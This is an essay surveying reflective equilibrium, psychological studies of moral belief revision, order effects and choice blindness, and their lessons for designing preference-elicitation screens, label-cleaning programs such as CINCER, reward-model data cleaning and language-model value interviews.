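Richard Brandt argued that how strongly a person holds an initial belief is no evidence that it is credible, so a coherent set of such beliefs may just be a coherent fiction. Peter Singer gave a reason to distrust some of them. Most people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, but not from diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else. Singer thinks this difference in reaction evolved when killing happened at close quarters, and that it has no moral importance.

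Defenders reply that Singer's argument is itself a background theory. Anyone who finds it convincing and revises her judgements accordingly has used the method. Singer thinks this makes the method nearly empty, since it can incorporate any criticism. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of this charge but points out that the method still rules out declaring in advance that one class of judgements is justified or that another doesn't count.

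Some evidence suggests that reflection is less effective than its defenders need it to be. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A person could learn about these effects and try to correct for them, but if her answer changed with the order of the problems, knowing that order matters wouldn't be enough for her to decide which answer to keep.

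Critics also disagree about whether the method changes a person's beliefs too little or too much. Some complain that the starting point determines everything, but Michael DePaul describes a radical version in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and gives up most of what she believed. Beisbart and colleagues observe that the amount of change in the formal model depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, so critics and defenders may be assuming different weights.

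Rawls accepted that one person might reach different equilibria depending on where she started and how her reflection went. Scanlon recommends going back to the point where two lines of reflection diverged and asking which decision made there seems better. If both still seem fine, he would accept that two views can be equally justified.

How much these objections matter for preferences depends on what the person is trying to find out. If there are moral facts about kidneys, coherent judgements could miss them. The only similar fact about which flat a woman should like is what she would want after thinking it over, so coherence can't mislead her in quite the same way. But if asking the questions in another order would have led her to a different flat, it is hard to say that the tool revealed her preference.

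### What a screen would need

A reconciliation screen based on this method has to let people rewrite principles. In the doctor's case, a screen offering only "keep Years" or "drop Years" would make her choose between giving up a judgement she was sure of and having no principle. She needed a way to change the principle, and might also have needed suggestions, since people don't always think of a points rule. After each rewrite, the system should check the new principle against all her judgements and against other standards such as transitivity, because her first amendment fixed one case but created a cycle elsewhere.

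Her initial answers also need to keep some weight. According to Freivogel and Cacean's *Introduction*, if faithfulness has no weight, the best states are all the theories with one principle, each with the commitments that follow from it. The person could adopt any principle and have perfectly coherent views, even if she held none of them at the start. The model prevents this by comparing her current commitments with her initial ones, not with those from the previous step. A system that saved only her latest answers couldn't make this comparison, so a series of small, reasonable changes could take her far from where she started without anyone noticing.

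However, first answers shouldn't all have the same weight. The doctor was sure about the patient who had waited seven years but could say little in support of the nurse. Beisbart and colleagues left such differences out to keep the model simple, but say they would be easy to add. The screen could ask the doctor how sure she is before showing her the conflict, so that seeing the principle doesn't influence her answer.

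### A proposal for language models

Brophy suggests applying the wide version of the method to *alignment*, making AI systems behave in line with human values. He argues that developers already do something similar when they start with a mass of contradictory human text and ratings, filter it, bring in general principles, test the results and repeat. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method has a language model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles.

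Brophy's main criticism is that the model changes its answers to fit the principles, and may interpret them flexibly, but a firm judgement about a case can't change the principles themselves. He would make the principles revisable. He also considers systems in which a set of explicit rules governs a language model, and thinks these could work if the rules carry a lot of weight but remain open to change.

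Brophy calls the method a valuable heuristic and defends it with philosophical argument rather than experiments. One could test it by giving two groups the same list of principles and a set of model answers that follow from those principles. One group could change only their verdicts on the answers, while the other could also change the principles. A month later, researchers would check which group still stood by its result.

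In Rawls's version of reflective equilibrium, the same person holds the judgements and the principles, so she can give up either. A company that collects ratings from thousands of people can rewrite its principles to fit the ratings, but it can't revise the raters' judgements for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same difficulty with proposals for philosophers to use the public's judgements in place of their own. To allow both judgements and principles to change, the company would have to go back to the raters, show them where their judgements conflict with a principle and ask what they want to change.

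## How people revise moral judgements, and whether they recognise their own answers

Reflective equilibrium depends on people noticing when a principle clashes with one of their judgements. Psychologists have tested whether people revise their views when nobody points out the clash. They have also tested whether people can recognise their own earlier answers, which every reconciliation screen relies on them to do.

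### A principle after a counterexample

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, chose a principle that most people accept: in life-or-death situations, "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Their counterexample was the Transplant dilemma, in which killing one person for his organs would save five dying patients. Nearly everyone thinks killing him is wrong, although it would save the most lives.

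Horne and colleagues compared two groups, neither of which rated the principle before the experiment's counterexample was introduced. Each group judged six short stories. One group's last story was the Transplant dilemma, while the other group never saw it and finished with a story that had no moral content. Both groups then rated the principle on a slider, along with five other statements that helped to hide the purpose of the experiment. They rated the principle again about six hours later. The slider had no numbers or marks, which made it hard for participants to remember and repeat their first rating.

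The first experiment had 195 participants, of whom 67 came back. The second had 373, with 117 in the final sample. Some of these rated the principle only in the later session. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen member of the comparison group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group. If the dilemma had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| When people rated the principle | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
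|---|---|---|
| Straight after the stories | 71% | 82% |
| Six hours later, for the second time | 66% | 80% |
| Six hours later, for the first time | – | 67% |

(For experiment 1, Horne and colleagues give differences of 0.79 and 0.59 standard deviations. Converting them to percentages assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve.)

The effect was fairly large and lasted at least until the evening. The bottom row is the most informative, because the people in it had no earlier rating to stay consistent with. It is also the weakest result, with 53 people and a p-value of 0.032. About two thirds of participants dropped out of each experiment, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who stayed.

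Horne and colleagues raise another possibility in a footnote, that some participants may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary" until they read the dilemma. If so, the dilemma changed how they understood the sentence but not what they believed. Horne and colleagues think most people would have thought of killing anyway. A preference tool could test this by letting people reword the principle. Adding "but never by killing a bystander" explains a person's view more clearly than moving a slider from 80 to 50.

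Participants also could not judge the Transplant dilemma again after rating the principle. If they could have, they might still have given up the principle more readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants gave up their rules, because most people feel more strongly about killing a patient than about choosing between two similar lotteries.

### The same cases in a different order

People's moral judgements also depend on the order in which they see the cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it did other people. The cases included versions of the two Singer compared, in which a bystander saves five people either by diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person (Switch) or by pushing someone in front of it (Push).

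They confirmed this in a larger experiment, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Each participant saw Switch and either Push or a variant in which the bystander drops the person through a trapdoor, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

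*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that this pattern is general, and that order affects judgements only of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when they have just judged an unacceptable one. The small change for Push suggests that "only" is too strong, but the firmer judgement clearly influenced the weaker one more than the reverse.

Half of the participants in the larger experiment were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these problems, or among those who said their opinions had been stable beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both actions the same rating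 when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, these figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Order may also affect people's principles, though this is less clear. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect. It is the usual justification for treating Push and Switch differently. At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants said whether they agreed with it. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap was wider when the order of another pair of cases had the same effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of those whom both orders encouraged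 to treat similar actions differently, and by 28% of those whom both encouraged to treat them alike. For people with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced many philosophers' judgements, and that they then picked a principle to justify those judgements. This would be the reverse of what Horne and colleagues hoped for, because the philosophers would be fitting their principles to unreliable judgements.

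However, the effect on the doctrine did not replicate in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. The confidence interval runs from 6 percentage points in the expected direction to 12 in the other, so it excludes the 16-point effect of 2012. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the questionnaire had changed. For example, participants answered unrelated questions about disasters between the trolley cases and the principles. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few for a useful comparison. The effect of order on judgements about cases is therefore well supported, but its effect on principles is in doubt.

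### Which judgement to show first

The order of the original questions can create a conflict or prevent one. Suppose a system checks people's ratings against the standard that only the number of deaths matters. In both Push and Switch, one person dies and five are saved, so rating them differently is a conflict. Leaving aside the few people who rated Switch as worse, the system would find a conflict for 76% of those who saw Switch first and 55% of those who saw Push first. Many in the Push-first group may have rated Switch more harshly only because they had just condemned pushing someone, so their lower rate of conflict doesn't necessarily mean they are more coherent.

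The order of judgements on the reconciliation screen could matter too, although none of these experiments showed people their own conflicting judgements in different orders. If the trolley results carry over, a firm judgement at the top of the screen will shift a weaker one below it towards agreement, and the person may not notice that the layout has influenced her. The position of a principle may also matter. Horne and colleagues' participants rated the principle just after reading a story that counts strongly against it. A screen that puts the worst counterexample directly above a principle tests it more harshly than one that also shows the ordinary cases it handles well.

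Showing the judgements side by side seems sensible but may not prevent the order effect, since the philosophers in the 2012 experiment had seen every case by the time they reached the question about the doctrine. Warning people about the effect may not prevent it either. When a reader asked what would happen if philosophers knew about it, Schwitzgebel replied that the effect could shrink, but could also grow, because a wish to be consistent may be part of the cause.

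A more reliable precaution is to randomise the order and record it. If a lot depends on the answer, the system can show the conflict again on another day with the order reversed. Someone who reverses her preference for C over A the first time and her preference for A over B the second has not settled which flat she prefers, and the system should record that instead of keeping only her latest answer.

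### Defending an answer one never gave

All this assumes that the judgements on the screen are the person's own. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested what happens when they are not. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

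Participants filled in the survey on a clipboard. Some statements on the first page were printed on a paper slip held on with weak glue. When participants folded this page behind the clipboard to fill in the next one, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so anyone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given a 9 to permitting it.

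The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated each position as a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that".

Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Hall and colleagues call this *choice blindness*, a failure to notice that the outcome you are given is not the one you chose.

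People missed reversals even on matters they cared about. The missed reversals moved a person's position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. When someone had given a 1 or a 9, they missed the reversal 31% of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching reversals, but politically active people caught more of them when the statements were about current issues.

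In their explanations, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. This figure comes from three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers and judged which side each one supported. Simple misreading doesn't explain this result well, because someone who mistook the reversed statement for the original would have defended their original view.

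Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions to begin with, since that would mean that half of Sweden had no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that some of the flexibility may be healthy, because few people know enough about a complicated dispute to justify an extreme position.

### Does the false answer last?

Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight after the discussion, so their study could not show whether the false answers had any lasting influence. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed the explanation for a week. Their main analysis covered 140 people recruited on a university campus, who used a tablet to rate twelve political statements, such as that all pupils should get free help with homework.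 The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale.

Half of the participants read out each answer and confirmed what it meant. The others also explained why they held that view. Every scale had a button next to it for changing the answer, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. Participants still corrected only about half of the false answers.

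Everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. Attitudes had shifted in both groups, and the shift lasted the week. It was considerably larger among people who had explained the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, while political involvement made no difference.

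The effect does not always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, swapped people's choices between faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, this changed people's preferences at first, but the change was gone a week later. The effect may last longer with political statements because people can argue for a position and may convince themselves by doing so.

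### Did people miss the change or keep quiet?

In these experiments, a reversal counts as missed if the participant doesn't report it. But people may notice that something is wrong and say nothing, especially if they assume the mistake is theirs. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened when the displayed choice was false, whether or not the participant reported it. The researchers conclude that people detect the change but hesitate to speak up, and they doubt that choice blindness is as general as earlier studies suggested.

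In three experiments, reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave participants hints about the experimenter's competence. People reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, which suggests that trust in the person presenting the record affects whether people challenge it.

Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy. They told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and they point out in their paper that everyone has ticked a wrong box at some time. They report that people seemed truly surprised when they learned about the trick. But they did not tell participants that the record might be wrong, because that would have revealed the trick.

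Reluctance to speak up could explain why many false answers went uncorrected, but it explains less well why attitudes were still different a week later. A person's pupils can also react to something the person never consciously notices. Whether people keep quiet or fail to notice, the system ends up with a confirmation of something they never said. The cause matters mainly for the remedy, since people who don't notice need to see more detail, while people who keep quiet need encouragement to object.

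### Showing people an accurate record

False records are more likely to reach a reconciliation screen than accurate ones, because they tend to contradict the person's other answers. If the woman looking for a flat prefers A to B to C, and a bug swaps the options in her third comparison, the system will find a cycle and ask her to resolve it. She may then spend time defending or revising a judgement she never made.

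The screen should therefore quote the original question, the options and the answer word for word. Even an accurate rewording can change how people respond. In the 2015 experiment, the questions about disasters offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the options stated how many people would die, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options stated how many would be saved. Suppose someone rejects a plan under which 600 of 800 people will die, and the screen later tells her that she rejected saving 200. She may not recognise her own answer, or may think it was a mistake. The same risk arises when a language model paraphrases a person's views.

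The screen should also show the date of the original answer, the circumstances the person had in mind, and what she had just been asked. A rating of 4 for Switch means something different if it came straight after Push. If possible, the layout should look like the original question, so that she has more than the text to help her recognise her answer.

The person needs a way to say that the record is wrong, separate from the button for changing her mind. When Hall and colleagues' participants caught a reversal, they usually said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and corrected the rating. If software had only a "change" button, the same correction would fix the answer but be logged as a change of mind, and the bug that caused the wrong record would go unnoticed.

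A button alone will not catch most errors, as the experiment with the tablet shows. Before it mentions any conflict, the system can ask whether each judgement is what the person meant, and say that the software sometimes gets this wrong. A stronger check is to ask the original question again without showing the stored answer. For a cycle of three flats, this takes three extra questions. If the new answer differs, the record may be wrong, or the person may be wavering, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants sometimes did.

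This check should come before any request for reasons, because explaining a false answer increased its effect on later attitudes. Designers should also avoid planting false answers to test whether users are paying attention, because the test could change the preferences the system is trying to learn.

A clear and confident explanation is weak evidence that a preference is settled, given how many people gave one for a view they had just rejected. This also casts some doubt on the reasons people tick when they revise or keep an answer, as in the retirement experiment by Benjamin and colleagues. Giving the same answer a week later is better evidence, but not conclusive, because the false answers still had an effect after a week. The later answer has to be compared with what the person said before she saw the screen to rule out that the system produced the preference, which is another reason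 to keep her first answers.

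## Sending doubtful training labels back to the annotator

Many machine-learning programs learn from examples labeled by people, called *annotators*. Some programs fit a model to an annotator's own earlier labels, compare each new label with the model's prediction, and send surprising labels back to her. The model changes as she labels more examples.

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a program that shows the annotator a surprising label next to an older one that helps explain the surprise. She can change either label.

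### How CINCER picks the two labels

CINCER takes examples one at a time. For each one, the model gives every possible label a probability. The program subtracts the probability of the annotator's label from the probability of the most likely label. If this difference, the *margin*, is below a threshold, the program stores her label and moves on. Otherwise it looks for a *counter-example*, a stored example that supports the model's prediction.

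The best counter-example is the one whose removal would most raise the probability of the annotator's new label. The program searches only stored examples with the label the model predicted, so that she can see why it is showing her this one.

Suppose the woman looking for a flat labels listings "visit" or "skip", and has just labelled one with a 30-minute commute "skip". CINCER uses a neural network or a similar classifier, but a weighted vote is easier to follow. Each stored flat votes for its own label, and its vote counts as 1 divided by the difference in commute, in minutes:

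| Stored flat | Label | Weight of vote | Probability of "skip" without this flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Visit | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 25 minutes | Visit | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 32 minutes | Visit | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 35 minutes | Skip | 0.2 | Not considered |

"Visit" gets 0.8 of the vote and "skip" gets 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. Teso and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 in their experiments, so the program would question this label. Removing the 32-minute flat raises the probability of "skip" the most, which makes it the counter-example. The woman sees that she would skip a flat 30 minutes away but visit one 32 minutes away. She can respond in four ways:

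| What she changes | 30-minute flat | 32-minute flat | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new label | Visit | Visit | She clicked the wrong button just now |
| The stored label | Skip | Skip | She clicked the wrong button earlier |
| Both | Visit | Skip | She mixed up the two listings |
| Neither | Skip | Visit | The 32-minute flat has a balcony |

The program then retrains the model on the labels as she leaves them. The program receives only the two labels, so she can't add information about the balcony. A model with data on balconies could fit both labels, whereas no ranking can fit a cycle of three flats. A large margin therefore shows that a label is surprising, but not that the woman has contradicted herself.

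### Estimating what a stored label does

Retraining a neural network once for every stored example would take far too long. *Influence functions* estimate how removing one example would change a prediction, without any retraining. They use the *gradient* of the loss on an example, which lists how much that loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. CINCER picks the stored example k with the highest score:

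```
score(k) = − g_newᵀ · C⁻¹ · g_k
```

Here g_new and g_k are the gradients for the new and the stored example, and C is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. If we ignore C, the score is high when the gradients point in opposite directions, which means that adjusting the model to fit one label makes it fit the other worse. Dividing by the curvature gives more weight to parameter changes that the rest of the data hardly restrict.

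The usual choice for C is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This works if training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks seldom reach one, and wrong labels distort the curvature further. Teso and colleagues found the resulting rankings unreliable, so they used the Fisher information matrix instead, which approximates the Hessian and never gives negative curvature. They computed it only for the last layer of the network, because the full matrix would be too large.

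The highest-scoring example may look nothing like the new one. Teso and colleagues suggest restricting the search to similar examples if this confuses people, but they expect a motivated annotator to correct a wrong label either way. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, since anyone can see that a 7 labelled "1" is wrong. Similarity matters more for preferences, because nobody can tell from a single listing that the label "visit" is wrong.

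### Experiments with simulated answers

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five public datasets, covering incomes, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They corrupted 20% of the training labels at random. The model started with 500 labelled examples from the newsgroup dataset, or 100 from each of the others, and a fifth of these labels were also wrong.

They do not mention using human annotators. They had corrupted the labels themselves, so they still had the correct ones, and a simulated annotator apparently supplied these whenever the program requested them.

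One baseline sent back the new label without a counter-example. Another found the counter-example but deleted it if the annotator stood by the new label. CINCER corrected 33–80% more labels than these alternatives with about the same number of questions, and its predictions were more accurate. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods. Both labels were already correct in only about 5% of its questions.

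This is good evidence that counter-examples help find random errors when the annotator knows the right answer. A person labelling her own preferences may not know it, and may change a label because the screen suggests she should.

### The model learned from the same person

CINCER checks new labels against earlier ones, which may also be wrong. If the woman labelled the 32-minute flat "visit" by mistake, that mistake is why the program flags her new label. With the correct label, "skip" would have had 0.7 of the vote. Showing her the counter-example, rather than the new label alone, gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

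This works less well when many labels share the same error. Suppose the first twenty listings give the commute in one direction and the later ones give the round trip. The model learns the pattern in the first twenty, so it flags her correct labels for the later flats, and all the counter-examples support the flags. A new job in another part of town would have a similar effect, even though none of her labels was a mistake. To deal with systematic errors, Teso and colleagues suggest an extension that corrects several counter-examples at once.

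Asking only about surprising labels also biases the result. With two possible labels, a questioned label can only change to the one the model predicted. Suppose the program asks the woman to recheck twenty labels for flats she has no real opinion about, and she answers as if tossing a coin. About ten labels will change, all to match the model's predictions. The model then fits her labels better, although it hasn't learnt anything about what she wants. To measure this effect, the program could also ask again about a random sample of unsurprising labels, much as Benjamin and colleagues showed people pairs of answers that already matched.

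A model can also flag answers from a perfectly consistent person because it was trained on too few of them. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer, and used four further rules to break ties. They trained a separate model on each session's 60 or so answers. In the larger study, models of the same simulated participant agreed on only 88.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same real participant agreed on 79.6%, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. So the small number of answers and the fitting method may account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person.

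### Comparisons used to train chatbots

Since 2021, researchers have applied similar ideas to *reward models*, which learn from people's comparisons of chatbot replies and then score new replies during training. Some researchers avoid the circularity by checking labels against separate data.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding comparisons that make a reward model worse at predicting the preferences in a small, carefully chosen validation set. To find annotators who prefer long replies regardless of quality, the method uses a validation set in which the better reply is always short. Human annotators examined 100 of the comparisons it flagged in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset, and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Deleting or reversing every flagged label would therefore lose many sound judgements. Even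 the 47 may include cases where the original annotator just had different taste.

Min and colleagues also simulated a non-expert, Bob, who adjusts how he labels after learning where his labelling differs from that of an expert, Alice. This resembles CINCER's use of counter-examples, except that CINCER has a person compare two of her own judgements rather than move towards someone else's.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that finds comparisons similar to those the reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence, and labels them again. Language models do much of this labelling, guided by human judgements. A later stage filters data automatically, using the reward model and a second model trained only on human-verified comparisons. The second model provides a partly independent check, but nobody asks the original annotators what they meant.

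Other methods change the data without collecting new labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. Suppose the model estimates only a 10% chance that an annotator really prefers the reply she chose. A weight of 1 keeps her answer, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it, since the model estimates a 90% chance that she prefers the other reply. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable, and like the error budgets in other preference tools, it overrules people without their knowledge.

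The number of comparisons such methods would flag depends heavily on the dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 1.44% of the comparisons in one dataset, 38.97% in Anthropic-HH and 47.77% in a third, or almost 170,000 comparisons. Sending that many back to annotators would be very expensive. When close to half of the data is flagged, it is also hard to be sure that the model is right and the people are wrong.

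*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, points out that preference data have no ground truth to check labels against, so it judges each method by the model trained on the cleaned data. A method can do well on this test by removing unusual judgements that the annotators really held.

The program in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) does return to the annotator. It selects labels that are probably wrong and can ask the same person about the same example several times. The argument is that repeated checks by one person can reduce errors about as well as hiring several people. The mathematical model is a simplification, since real annotators' errors may be correlated. If the woman always misreads round trips as one-way journeys, asking her again won't help.

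### Do people give the same answer twice?

It is worth checking that an annotator has a preference before asking her to correct it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators' answers are *non-attitudes*, which people give because the task requires an answer. One sign of a non-attitude is that the person answers the same question differently on another occasion. When the researchers left out the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

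How often people repeat their answers depends on the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one reply only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, a result that random choice could easily produce. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike pairs of replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated the pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. It is probably easier to judge how alike two replies are than which is better.

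The kidney-allocation studies have more data on repeated answers. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, only 5 of 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so least often when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

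People who took more features into account were less consistent, so excluding inconsistent annotators could remove those who consider the patients most thoroughly as well as those who answer carelessly.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each person's answers. The model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and rules were both stable. A program like CINCER would therefore probably question people in the unstable group more often.

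### What people say about their decisions

A person may also follow a sensible rule that the model can't represent. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney. Each explained their choices in three comparisons, two of which were among Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs.

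Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Many models of such decisions give each feature a fixed weight, so some of these people's answers would look like errors even if they applied their rules perfectly.

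Four participants changed their views during the interview. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, then took them into account as a sign of quality of life. A program comparing this answer with earlier ones would find a conflict, but the later answer reflects more thought. Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone who fills in missing details differently each time may give different answers even if her values stay the same.

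### Repeating the question before showing a conflict

Suppose someone departs from her usual answer to close questions 13% of the time, about as often as Boerstler and colleagues' participants did on controversial pairs, and each departure is independent of the others. If a screen shows her two such answers, there is a 24% chance (1 − 0.87²) that at least one is not her usual answer. With three answers, as in a cycle, the chance is 34%. The real figures are higher because the answers she sees conflict, and conflicting answers are more likely than others to include one that is not her usual answer.

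Asking the annotator again without showing her old answer can catch errors in the record, and it also helps here. On the same assumptions, her two answers will differ 23% of the time. If they match, the chance that both differ from her usual answer is only about 2%. So a conflict between answers she has repeated is much more likely to reflect what she thinks.

The repeated answer is also new evidence that does not come from the model. The program should mix repeated questions with others and change the order of the options and features, as in the kidney studies, so that people are less likely to remember their earlier answers.

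One repetition is not always enough. Some of Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose each patient about half the time, and two answers from such a person match about half the time by chance. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator's answers are consistent but don't measure what the researchers intended.

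If the two answers differ, the program still has to select one. In the study with 404 participants, some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right from the choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

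## Language models that interview a person about their values

A language model can ask people for their reasons, follow up on each answer and summarize their view for them to check. People can explain why one case differs from another, which they can't do by choosing from fixed options. But the model also picks the questions and writes the summaries, so it can hide a conflict among their preferences as easily as reveal one.

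In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested an early method called *generative active task elicitation*, in which a language model writes each question based on the person's earlier answers. They gave 388 people five minutes each to specify which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some answered questions from GPT-4, and others wrote a paragraph or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. Its predictions were better after questions than after a written paragraph in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every comparison that included them, though the experiment was too small to confirm this for the topic of stealing bread.

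One person wrote in a paragraph that email addresses must end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Nobody showed the person that the rule and the judgement conflicted. The questioning method might not have caught the conflict either, because it has no step that looks for contradictions. People can leave a contradiction unresolved without knowing it, and GPT-4's predictions of their answers then depend on how it handles the contradiction.

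### How the reflective dialogue works

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment adds a step in which the system states its guess at the person's rule. Blair, Larson and Law introduced the method in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and published a shorter account as *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

In their main example, a person teaches the system what "respectful" behaviour means in a simple game. Four agents each own an orchard in one quarter of a 6 × 6 grid scattered with apples and garbage. The blue agent earns points for apples and nothing for garbage, and the person judges how it treats its neighbours.

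The program starts with more than 1,000 recorded clips of the game. It converts each clip to numbers, groups similar clips, and picks the one closest to the middle of each group, so that a handful of examples covers a wide range of behaviour. For each clip picked, the person says in one to three sentences whether the blue agent is respectful and why.

A language model then reads text versions of the clips, with her explanations, and guesses which features of the agent's behaviour she is using. It also suggests some that she hasn't mentioned. In a sample message, the system writes that whether the agent stays in its own orchard seems to be a key factor, and that she could also consider whether it helps pick up garbage or "steals apples from other agents". She replies in her own words, so she can accept the guess, reject it or add an exception. If her view has changed, she can go back and explain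 the first clips again.

Next, the system looks for clips it can't yet classify. For each clip in a separate pool, the model estimates the probability that she would call it respectful, p(1), or disrespectful, p(0). The program calculates:

```
uncertainty = 1 − |p(1) − p(0)|
```

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The program asks her about the clip with the highest uncertainty, adds her explanation to the record and recalculates. It repeats this until every clip's uncertainty is below a threshold.

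The conversation itself then serves as the reward model. The program gives a language model a description of the game, the full conversation and a new clip, and the model answers 1 for respectful or 0 for disrespectful. Another program could use these answers to train an agent, although Blair and colleagues didn't train one.

### What happens to a contradiction

A participant might call the blue agent disrespectful for entering a neighbour's orchard in one clip and respectful for doing the same in another. Some participants answered this way because they thought entering was fine if the neighbour had done it first. In a conversation, a participant can state this condition, which resolves the apparent conflict.

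If she doesn't think of it, the system may not ask. At this point the language model looks for the features behind her answers, and nothing in the procedure checks the answers against each other. A contradiction might come up indirectly, because conflicting explanations should bring the two probabilities closer together and prompt a question about a similar clip. But the program would ask the same question if she had said too little, and it would show her a new clip instead of her two conflicting answers.

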